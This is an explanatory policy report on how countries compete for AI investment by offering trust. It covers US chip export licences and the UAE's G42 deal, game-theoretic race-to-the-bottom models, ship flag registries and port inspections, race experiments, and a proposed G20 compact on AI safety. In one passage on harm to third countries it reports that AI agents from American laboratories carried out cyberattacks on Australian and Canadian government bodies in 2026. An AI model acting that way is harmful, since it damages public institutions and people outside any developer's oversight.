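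Canada nonetheless received about $100 of private AI investment per person in 2025, compared with about $85 in Britain, according to Stanford HAI's totals. Canada was attracting AI companies before it had an AI safety policy. Google, Facebook and DeepMind opened laboratories in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton in 2016 and 2017, mainly to be near researchers whom Canadian universities had supported for decades. DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory in 2023 as its parent company cut costs, while the bill was still before Parliament.

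## Can a country win AI data centres by giving security guarantees?

Britain and Singapore offered trustworthiness to companies, which could easily do without it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered it to the American government, which decides who may buy the best AI chips. AI data centres need chips, so the American government's trust can decide whether an investment happens at all.

### How American chip licences work

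American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips, and American export law covers those chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers need a licence. It restricted sales to China in 2022 and a year later extended licensing to countries from which chips might reach China, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that in July 2026 it gave up plans for a replacement. The best chips still formally need a licence everywhere, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries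 and for companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that those companies need a licence wherever they install the chips, including in Malaysia and Singapore. For some chips sold to China itself, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

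### How G42 won American approval

G42, the UAE's main AI company, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had used equipment from China's Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared it would pass American technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In February 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

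Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 two months later. Microsoft (2024) announced that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board and that G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. They consulted both governments and Republican and Democratic members of Congress when drafting it. The agreement requires the companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks.

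The licences followed over two years.

| Date | Who could receive chips in the UAE | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies | No licence needed |

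The A100 dates from 2020 and is many times weaker than the GB300, so G42's 35,000 chips were a much larger grant than either of Microsoft's.

Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including about $10.1 billion on data centres and cloud equipment. The rest covers its stake in G42 and local running costs. In November 2025, Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the country, nearly 100 of them engineers, so the money has brought far more infrastructure than research.

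### What G42 and its partners have built

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus for AI data centres. The Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site that would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a project of G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

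The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said at the time that 200 megawatts would follow in 2026, and the embassy has since raised the figure to 500. The first forecast was closer. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that G42 had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the campus. American chips had begun to arrive by May.

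The rest of the campus may not be built on one site. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the UAE decided to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the project as a target. The American conditions dealt mainly with theft, hacking and smuggling, and no audit of G42 could remove the danger of a missile strike.

Much of this money is Emirati. G42 is building the campus, and Emirati companies buy many of the chips. So the American licences partly allowed the UAE to spend its own money at home, which is different from attracting a foreign investor. Microsoft's spending on data centres is a clearer case of the UAE winning foreign investment.

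### Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Saudi Arabia obtained similar permission with a much shorter record. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Xiao saying that G42 had spent more than two years proving itself a reliable partner. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, was founded only in May 2025. That November, hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to receive up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

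The allowance covered only a small part of Humain's plans. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the company wanted 600,000 Nvidia chips and that Elon Musk had announced a 500-megawatt data centre with it. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller project of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. At the same power per chip, G42's 35,000 chips would need about 109 megawatts, roughly half the capacity it has finished in Abu Dhabi. Both countries therefore need repeated American approvals, which gives Washington leverage over them after the first delivery.

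Security guarantees can win a data centre only where the supplier's government would otherwise refuse the chips. American officials have worried that smugglers in Malaysia divert chips to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. That July Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transhipping American AI chips. But Malaysia is not in the groups of countries for which BIS enforces licensing, so an American company can install chips there without anything like G42's guarantees. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Oracle announced investments totalling $10.7 billion in Malaysian cloud and AI facilities.

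### What the UAE promised, and who checks it

The Emirati promises come from several documents, including the 2024 company agreement, the May 2025 government framework and the licence conditions.

| Promise | Who checks |
|---|---|
| Protect chips from theft, hacking and resale | Outside auditors and both governments |
| Screen customers, and reserve the campus for large American cloud companies and approved providers | Both governments and the American operators |
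| Report on the chips | BIS |
| Match Emirati AI projects with investment in American AI infrastructure | A working group of both governments |
| Meet American standards on data protection and responsible AI | Microsoft's and G42's own compliance staff |

*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) lists regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. It does not name the auditors or say that they would publish their findings. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

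Screening customers matters because a company can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese developer could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi over the internet, and counting the chips in the building would not reveal it. G42 is therefore testing what it calls a common operating picture, which would let American officials see in real time who is using its chips. The embassy says that the system tracks every workload cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has praised the system and called it voluntary. G42 could in principle switch it off, but it would then risk losing access to the next generation of chips, without which an AI data centre soon falls behind.

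This is bonding, like a foreign company's listing in New York, but the American officials who judge the UAE's promises also want its investment and military help. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* reports that some members of Congress worry about financial ties between Tahnoon and Trump. One of them, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, said the chip decision looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. An outsider cannot tell from an American approval alone whether G42 passed a hard test or officials had other reasons to approve.

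### Do any of the promises make AI safer?

Almost all of these guarantees concern who may use the chips. An approved customer could train a dangerous model on the Abu Dhabi campus without breaking any of the promises on theft, resale or screening. The May 2025 framework does not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or delay a release.

The partial exception is the agreement between Microsoft and G42. G42 announced that the agreement committed both companies to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security", and Microsoft lists responsible AI among the subjects it covers. But neither company's announcement specifies a test that a model must pass, and the companies enforce the standards on themselves. In 2025 they and a local university set up a foundation in Abu Dhabi to research and promote responsible AI. It can recommend practices but has no power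 over any data centre.

Security does overlap with safety. Thieves who copied a powerful model could remove its safeguards, so guarding the servers protects people far from the UAE. Screening customers can keep out criminals as well as Chinese companies. G42's monitoring system records every workload, so it might also reveal when somebody is training a model above the thresholds in California's or the EU's laws. Nobody has announced plans to use it that way, and for now the records serve to show that no forbidden customer is using the chips.

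Calling the Emirati campus a safe place for AI therefore mixes two meanings of "safe". The UAE has offered the United States safety from rivals, whereas López and Teo were talking about AI that people can trust not to harm them.

### Did the guarantees win the investment?

The order of events supports the view that security guarantees won the UAE investment. G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft invested within months. Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to get licences for the UAE under the Biden administration, largely because of its work to meet the administration's security conditions. In March 2026 American officials promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). An Emirati company that kept Huawei's equipment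 and refused audits would probably have received neither the investment nor the chips.

But other countries would have accepted the same conditions and have no such campus. The UAE also had land, electricity and a lot of money. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's present demand, which few governments could consider supplying. BIS does not enforce the licence requirement for Britain, yet OpenAI paused its data-centre project there, partly over energy costs. Emirati capital also attracts American companies. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion when OpenAI signed a set of agreements in Abu Dhabi in late 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

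Both readings can be partly right. Suppose a data centre would earn 20 in a country with cheap power and 12 in a country with expensive power, and neither country can have chips without a security guarantee, which costs 3. If only the second country gives the guarantee, it wins the data centre with a profit of 9. If both give it, the first wins with a profit of 17. The guarantee is worth 17 to the first country, which would have no data centre without it. But when both countries have given the guarantee, the one with cheaper power wins, and any determined government can copy a guarantee more easily than a power supply.

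The July 2026 decision fits the second reading better. In March the State Department had acknowledged that G42's secure environment was operating, but G42 still needed licences. The UAE then helped the United States in its war with Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave the UAE's defence partnership and its support in the war as the main reasons for removing the licence requirement, followed by its commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. The Jerusalem Post, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Emirati officials had lobbied for years and approached the White House directly after the war began. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that helping against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

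Washington also attached a condition about corporate nationality. The approvals for the eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, have no end date. Those for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, under the rule published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep their status. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means, though Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to be mainly owned by American investors. The owners' nationality would matter much less if monitoring had fully settled American doubts.

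The value of a guarantee also depends on US decisions that the UAE does not control. That value is high while licences are scarce, and it would fall if BIS let other Gulf states buy chips freely. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for such deals. A guarantee could become more valuable if Congress passes one of the chip-control bills that its members wanted in the annual defence bill in November 2026, though a stricter law might also restrict the UAE.

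Events in April 2027 will give better evidence than any so far of whether security guarantees are enough. BIS says it will judge applications from Emirati companies according to American interests, and will consider each applicant's compliance record. If G42 is still Emirati and BIS renews its approval because of its audits, verified promises will have taken the place of American ownership. If G42 has to sell itself to American investors to keep buying chips, the UAE will have secured its data centres partly by giving up control of the company that builds them.

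## When does competition on trust raise safety standards worldwide, and when does it lower them?

The UAE won its data centres with promises about who could use the chips, but those promises did little to make AI models safer. A government can attract investment by being trusted while people elsewhere remain as exposed to harm as before. Whether competition between jurisdictions makes the world safer depends on which rules companies prefer when they can move between jurisdictions, and on how much of the possible harm the competing governments take into account.

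### Two governments and six units of investment

Suppose two governments, A and B, compete for 6 units of mobile investment. Each chooses strict or lax safety rules, and strict rules spare that government's own people 2 units of harm. If both choose the same rules, they split the investment equally. If they choose differently, all of it goes to the government whose rules companies prefer. The table shows each government's investment plus averted harm, with A's total first.

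| Rules | Companies prefer lax rules | Companies prefer strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| A strict, B lax | 2 and 6 | 8 and 0 |
| Both lax | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

When companies prefer lax rules, government A does better with lax rules, whatever government B chooses. A's payoff is 6 instead of 5 if B is strict, and 3 instead of 2 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. When companies prefer strict rules, A does better with strict rules. Its payoff is 5 instead of 0 if B is strict, and 8 instead of 3 if B is lax, so both governments choose strict rules.

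Governments have reason to join a race to the bottom only when the investment they would otherwise lose is worth more than the harm their rules avert. If only 1 of the 6 units of investment moved when the rules differed, a strict government facing a lax one would keep 2 units and avert 2 units of harm, for a total of 4, compared with 3 if it relaxed its rules too. Studies of environmental rules found that little industry moved between countries, so a government that fears losing a lot of investment may weaken its rules when it would have done better to keep them.

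The governments in this game ignore harm to third countries. Breese reports that in 2026, AI agents from American laboratories carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia and Canada, whose voters have no say over American rules. Suppose that nearly all the harm from lax rules falls abroad. Strict rules now avert only 0.5 units of harm at home and cost the government 1 to enforce, while each lax government causes 4 units of harm in third countries. Two strict governments get 2.5 each and two lax ones get 3 each, so A and B would choose lax rules even if they negotiated an agreement, and third countries would suffer 8 units of harm.

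If companies preferred strict rules, competition would protect third countries better than that agreement. A strict government facing a lax one would get 5.5 and its rival nothing, so both governments would choose strict rules. But a trust premium mostly rewards qualities that customers notice, so competition on trust is more likely to make AI more reliable in everyday use than to prevent disasters abroad.

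### What pushes standards up or down

Safety standards can rise even if no company relocates, because other jurisdictions copy Californian and European rules and companies must follow those rules to sell in California and Europe. Governments can also share the work of testing, which helps countries that cannot afford their own experts.

Copying can also lower standards. New York dropped its audits and its ban on dangerous releases when it aligned its law with California's. Governments also match their rivals' cuts. Texas and Nevada loosened their company laws two months after Delaware did, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because of complaints about competitiveness. None of these governments waited for companies to leave in large numbers before acting.

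A government can also keep a strict law and not enforce it. Companies then spend little on compliance, and customers who cannot tell whether anyone is checking may trust the country as if the law were enforced. Companies can also gain trust without strict checks when customers treat certificates from different private certifiers alike. As with European crypto licences, the most lenient certifier then has the advantage, unless somebody publishes how often the products it approves fail.

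### Ships and their flags

Shipping has decades of data on this kind of competition. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, whose law applies on board and whose government must make sure the ship is safe. Countries such as Panama and Liberia run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and which critics call flags of convenience. Like a company charter, a ship's flag can change without the ship, crew or cargo moving.

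ITF's *Flag state performance*, on the website of an international federation of transport unions, lists lower costs, looser crewing rules and less vigorous regulation as the attractions of flags of convenience for shipowners, and adds that a more reputable flag can be a competitive handicap. The unions campaign against these flags, but owners' choices support their account, since Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's cargo capacity.

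In the simple game, this would be the left-hand column, and standards would sink towards the laxest registry. Fourteen European governments prevented this in 1982 by agreeing to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), is voluntary and now has 27 members. Inspectors check whether visiting ships meet international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, or ban it from the region's ports. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions and 19 bans.

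The Paris MoU also places flags on a white, grey or black list, based on three years of inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as acceptable, with a margin for chance. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections in 2023–25, so the benchmark was 401 detentions, with a margin of about 32 either way. Panama had 338 detentions, below the white-list limit of 369. More than 433 would have put it on the black list.

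| Flag | List | Inspections, 2023–25 | Share that led to detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | White | 1,742 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 4.4% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 31.9% |

The lists give shipowners a reason to avoid the worst flags. A ship needs a white-listed flag to count as low-risk, and inspectors may go two or three years without inspecting a low-risk ship but check a high-risk one about every six months. In 2025 the ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections and 20 per cent of detentions. The three big open registries are all on the white list and accounted for 35 per cent of inspections.

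Registries also advertise their grades. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus retains position on Paris MoU White List* (2026) reports that Cypriot shipowners celebrated their flag's place as proof of its "exceptional quality". Cyprus ranked 22nd of the 40 white-listed flags. But being on the white list helps Norwegian and Panamanian ships equally in qualifying as low-risk, although Panama's ships are more than four times as likely to be detained. Like the grey list for money laundering, the white list rewards flags for meeting a minimum standard and gives them little reason to go much further.

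### Did port inspections make ships safer?

The detention rate in Paris MoU ports fell from about 9.5 per cent in 2000 to a little over 3 per cent in 2010. It reached a low of 2.94 per cent in 2020, then rose to 4.27 per cent in 2022 and was 4.18 per cent in 2025. The Paris MoU calls the recent level a concern and has found no single type of defect that explains it. Inspectors have focused more on risky ships since 2011, so the early and late figures are hard to compare, but the large fall before then is difficult to explain unless ships improved.

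The Paris MoU's flag lists have changed less. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* reports 41 white, 18 grey and 14 black flags for 2018. The figures for 2025 are 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black.

Shipowners did not return to the strictest flags as standards rose. The Marshall Islands had a small registry in 2000 and now has one of the three largest, with a detention rate below the average for all ships. It seems to have offered foreign owners low costs and a record good enough to avoid trouble in port. *Flagging Standards*, by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, describes the result as competition for the middle ground, in which open registries raised their standards while traditional maritime countries relaxed theirs to keep their ships. Port inspections, strikes by dockworkers and seafarers, and trade restrictions helped to raise the lowest standards.

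The inspectors also police the certifiers. Most flags let private companies, called recognised organisations, survey ships for them, and the shipowner usually pays. When inspectors detain a ship for a defect that its certifier should have caught, they record the certifier's name. In 2018 they held certifiers partly responsible for 97 of 566 detentions. From 2023 to 2025, they held the large Norwegian certifier DNV partly responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, and a group of small certifiers that the Paris MoU lists only as "other" partly responsible for 35 in 342.

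A certifier's record affects how often inspectors check its customers' ships, so a shipowner who chooses the easiest certifier may face more inspections. About 93 per cent of the inspections in the Paris MoU's three-year table involved certifiers with its top grade, so choosing the easiest certifier has evidently not become the norm. Port inspectors check the ship itself and publish the results, whereas a country that accepts foreign certificates without checking ships itself learns of a bad one only after an accident.

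Detention rates do not capture all the harms of lax registration. Vuillemey, in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, finds that shipping firms have increasingly separated legal from ultimate ownership, placed each ship in its own subsidiary and used flags of convenience, mainly to escape regulation and lawsuits. Victims of a spill may then be able to sue only a company that owns nothing except the damaged ship. Some owners also switch to a "last-voyage flag" before scrapping a ship. Inspecting a ship cannot show whether its owner could pay for a disaster. An AI developer could likewise pass every test and still keep its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

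Ships that never call at a member's port escape its inspectors, even if they pass close to its coast. The Paris MoU also warns of false flags and fraudulent certificates. The problem is worse for AI, because anyone can download an openly distributed model even if its developer never sets up in the country. Narayan acknowledged in October 2026 that such models make it impossible for Britain to be an "isolated island".

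The countries that rent out their flags may gain little from it. A commentary in Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, argues that registry offices usually operate in big maritime centres far from the country concerned, and that more of the money reaches private bank accounts than welfare services. It also criticises registries that blame their failures on a lack of resources, since they collect fees for the work.

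### Does deregulating to win the AI race defeat itself?

The American government and several developers describe AI as a race that countries with strict rules will lose. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to stay ahead, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It tests the three promises behind that belief: a lasting technological lead, faster innovation and greater national security. It disputes the first by citing benchmark results from 2024 and early 2025, when the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If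 rivals can catch up that quickly, a country that weakens its rules gains an advantage that lasts only months, while the risks last much longer.

The article bases its security argument on how easily AI spreads. It argues that weaker rules would leave a country more exposed to disinformation and hacking in the near term, and later to groups that use AI to make biological weapons. In the long term, rivals would race to deploy systems they cannot control. Each country would also suffer from the others' deregulation, since weapons and runaway systems can cause harm across borders. In the two-government game, companies prefer lax rules, but those rules harm the governments that adopt them.

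Those who want lighter rules argue that a strict country loses influence as well as investment. If developers leave, its regulators have nobody to inspect, and the developers answer to governments that care less about safety. This argument has some force for place rules, since American officials could delay Britain's tests of Anthropic's models because Anthropic is an American company. It is weaker for product rules, because the EU can fine or restrict developers that have no laboratory in Europe. A country with few customers and no developers has little influence of either kind, whether its rules are strict or lax.

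The main dispute is over how long a lead lasts. The benchmark gap that Abiri cites would matter less if a small lead could grow by itself. On 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. If a country with a three-month lead could use it to build better AI faster than its rivals, three months might be decisive. But the institute also thought AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control them, in which case the leading country would reach the danger first. The institute said it was highly uncertain, and neither side can yet prove its case.

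### What race models and experiments show

Game theorists have studied how competing developers choose between speed and safety. In a simple example, two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each has an even chance of winning if they work equally fast. A developer that skips safety work always beats a careful rival, but any winner that skipped it risks losing everything in an accident.

| Developers' choices | Accident risk of 30% | Accident risk of 60% |
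|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 each | 50 each |
| One unsafe, one safe | 70 and 0 | 40 and 0 |
| Both unsafe | 35 each | 20 each |

At a risk of 30 per cent, each developer does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does, and both end up worse off than if they had been careful. At 60 per cent, a developer does better by being careful if its rival is careful (50 against 40), but by skipping safety if its rival skips it (20 against 0). Two careful developers will then stay careful only while they trust each other. The table leaves out harm to outsiders, which would make the unsafe outcomes worse without changing either developer's choice.

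In 2020, the computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors built a richer model in which developers choose repeatedly and copy more successful rivals. They found that regulation helps most when risk is moderate, because safe development is then best for everyone but developers that rush still do better than their rivals. At low risk, rules can delay useful technology, and at high risk, developers have enough reason to be careful without them. In 2022, they found that voluntary safety commitments could reduce unsafe work without overregulation, provided that developers faced sanctions for breaking them.

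*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, in pairs, chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. Safe development moved a participant forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if the participant won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

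The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose unsafe development about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. With other conditions equal, participants had roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it.

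The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen unsafe development, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

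The experiment also differs greatly from real AI policy. Individuals played a game in which the risk fell only on the person who took it. Every participant was in a race, so we cannot tell from the results how people behave without one. But the strong effect of an opponent's choice fits what American states did with their company laws. It suggests that the first cut in safety rules may matter more for the cuts that follow elsewhere than for the advantage it brings.

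### Can governments agree on a floor?

A shared minimum standard would stop governments from competing by setting weaker rules. Mutual recognition is one way to establish such a standard, because companies gain from it too. If four countries each require a safety test that costs 5, a developer selling in all four pays 20 without mutual recognition and 5 with it. But mutual recognition would also give developers the same reason crypto companies have to seek approval wherever it is easiest to get.

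Recognition of foreign certificates therefore needs a minimum test and a right to recheck. The EU's AI Act lets certifiers outside the EU approve high-risk AI systems if their government has an agreement with the EU. Experience in shipping suggests also inspecting the product itself and publishing each certifier's failures. AI systems would be harder to inspect than ships, because a dangerous ability may appear only in rare circumstances, while a broken fire door is easy to see.

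National institutes have begun to test models together. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. In November 2024, ten governments, including Singapore's, Japan's and Canada's, launched a network of such institutes, and some members tried the same tests on one of Meta's models. They learned that small differences in method could change the results, so countries will need to agree on methods before they can rely on each other's tests.

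Joint testing also reduces the investment a country can win by testing well, because a shared result, like a portable certificate, gives a developer no reason to move there. A government competing on trust might therefore want to keep its tests to itself. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, which could make AI safer there but would weaken whatever advantage the institute gives London.

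Burnham's larger plan is a global code. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 large countries, the EU and the African Union. On 30 November 2026 Burnham said he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

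Independent checks are the proposal most likely to change what developers do, because developers can meet a duty to be open by publishing documents they wrote themselves. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested placing the experts inside the laboratories. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. An embedded inspector would see more, but would need permission from the developer or its home government, usually the American one.

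The G20 brings together the governments that host nearly all frontier developers, so it could in principle settle the two-government game. It also includes countries that host few or none, such as Indonesia and South Africa, whose people would bear some of the harm that host governments ignore. But it cannot compel its members. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that in September American officials were pressing other members not to create new bodies to govern AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Stan adds that even non-binding G20 language becomes a reference point for national governments.

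President Trump's position is unclear. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's attitude. By November, Burnham was using Trump's word "guardrails".

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common safeguards through the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law. Waiting makes sense if strict rules would drive developers away and an agreement is likely. It is risky if every government reasons the same way, because they could all end up waiting for each other.

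The history of port inspections suggests that a smaller group could start without the countries that host the developers. The fourteen governments that founded the Paris MoU did not need the consent of Panama or Liberia because they controlled their own ports, and they agreed to use that power in the same way. A possible group for AI already exists. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, have joined a Norwegian and Finnish call for international control of AI.

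Suppose a joint safety test would cost a developer 12 a year and each country's market brings it a profit of 1 a year. If a single country demanded the test, the developer would withdraw its product there, but 20 countries acting together offer a profit of 20, so the developer would take the test. Countries would find it harder to carry out a threat to refuse an AI model than a threat to refuse ships at their ports. European countries can turn away 19 ships a year with little harm to themselves, whereas a country that refused a leading AI model would deprive its own companies and hospitals of it.
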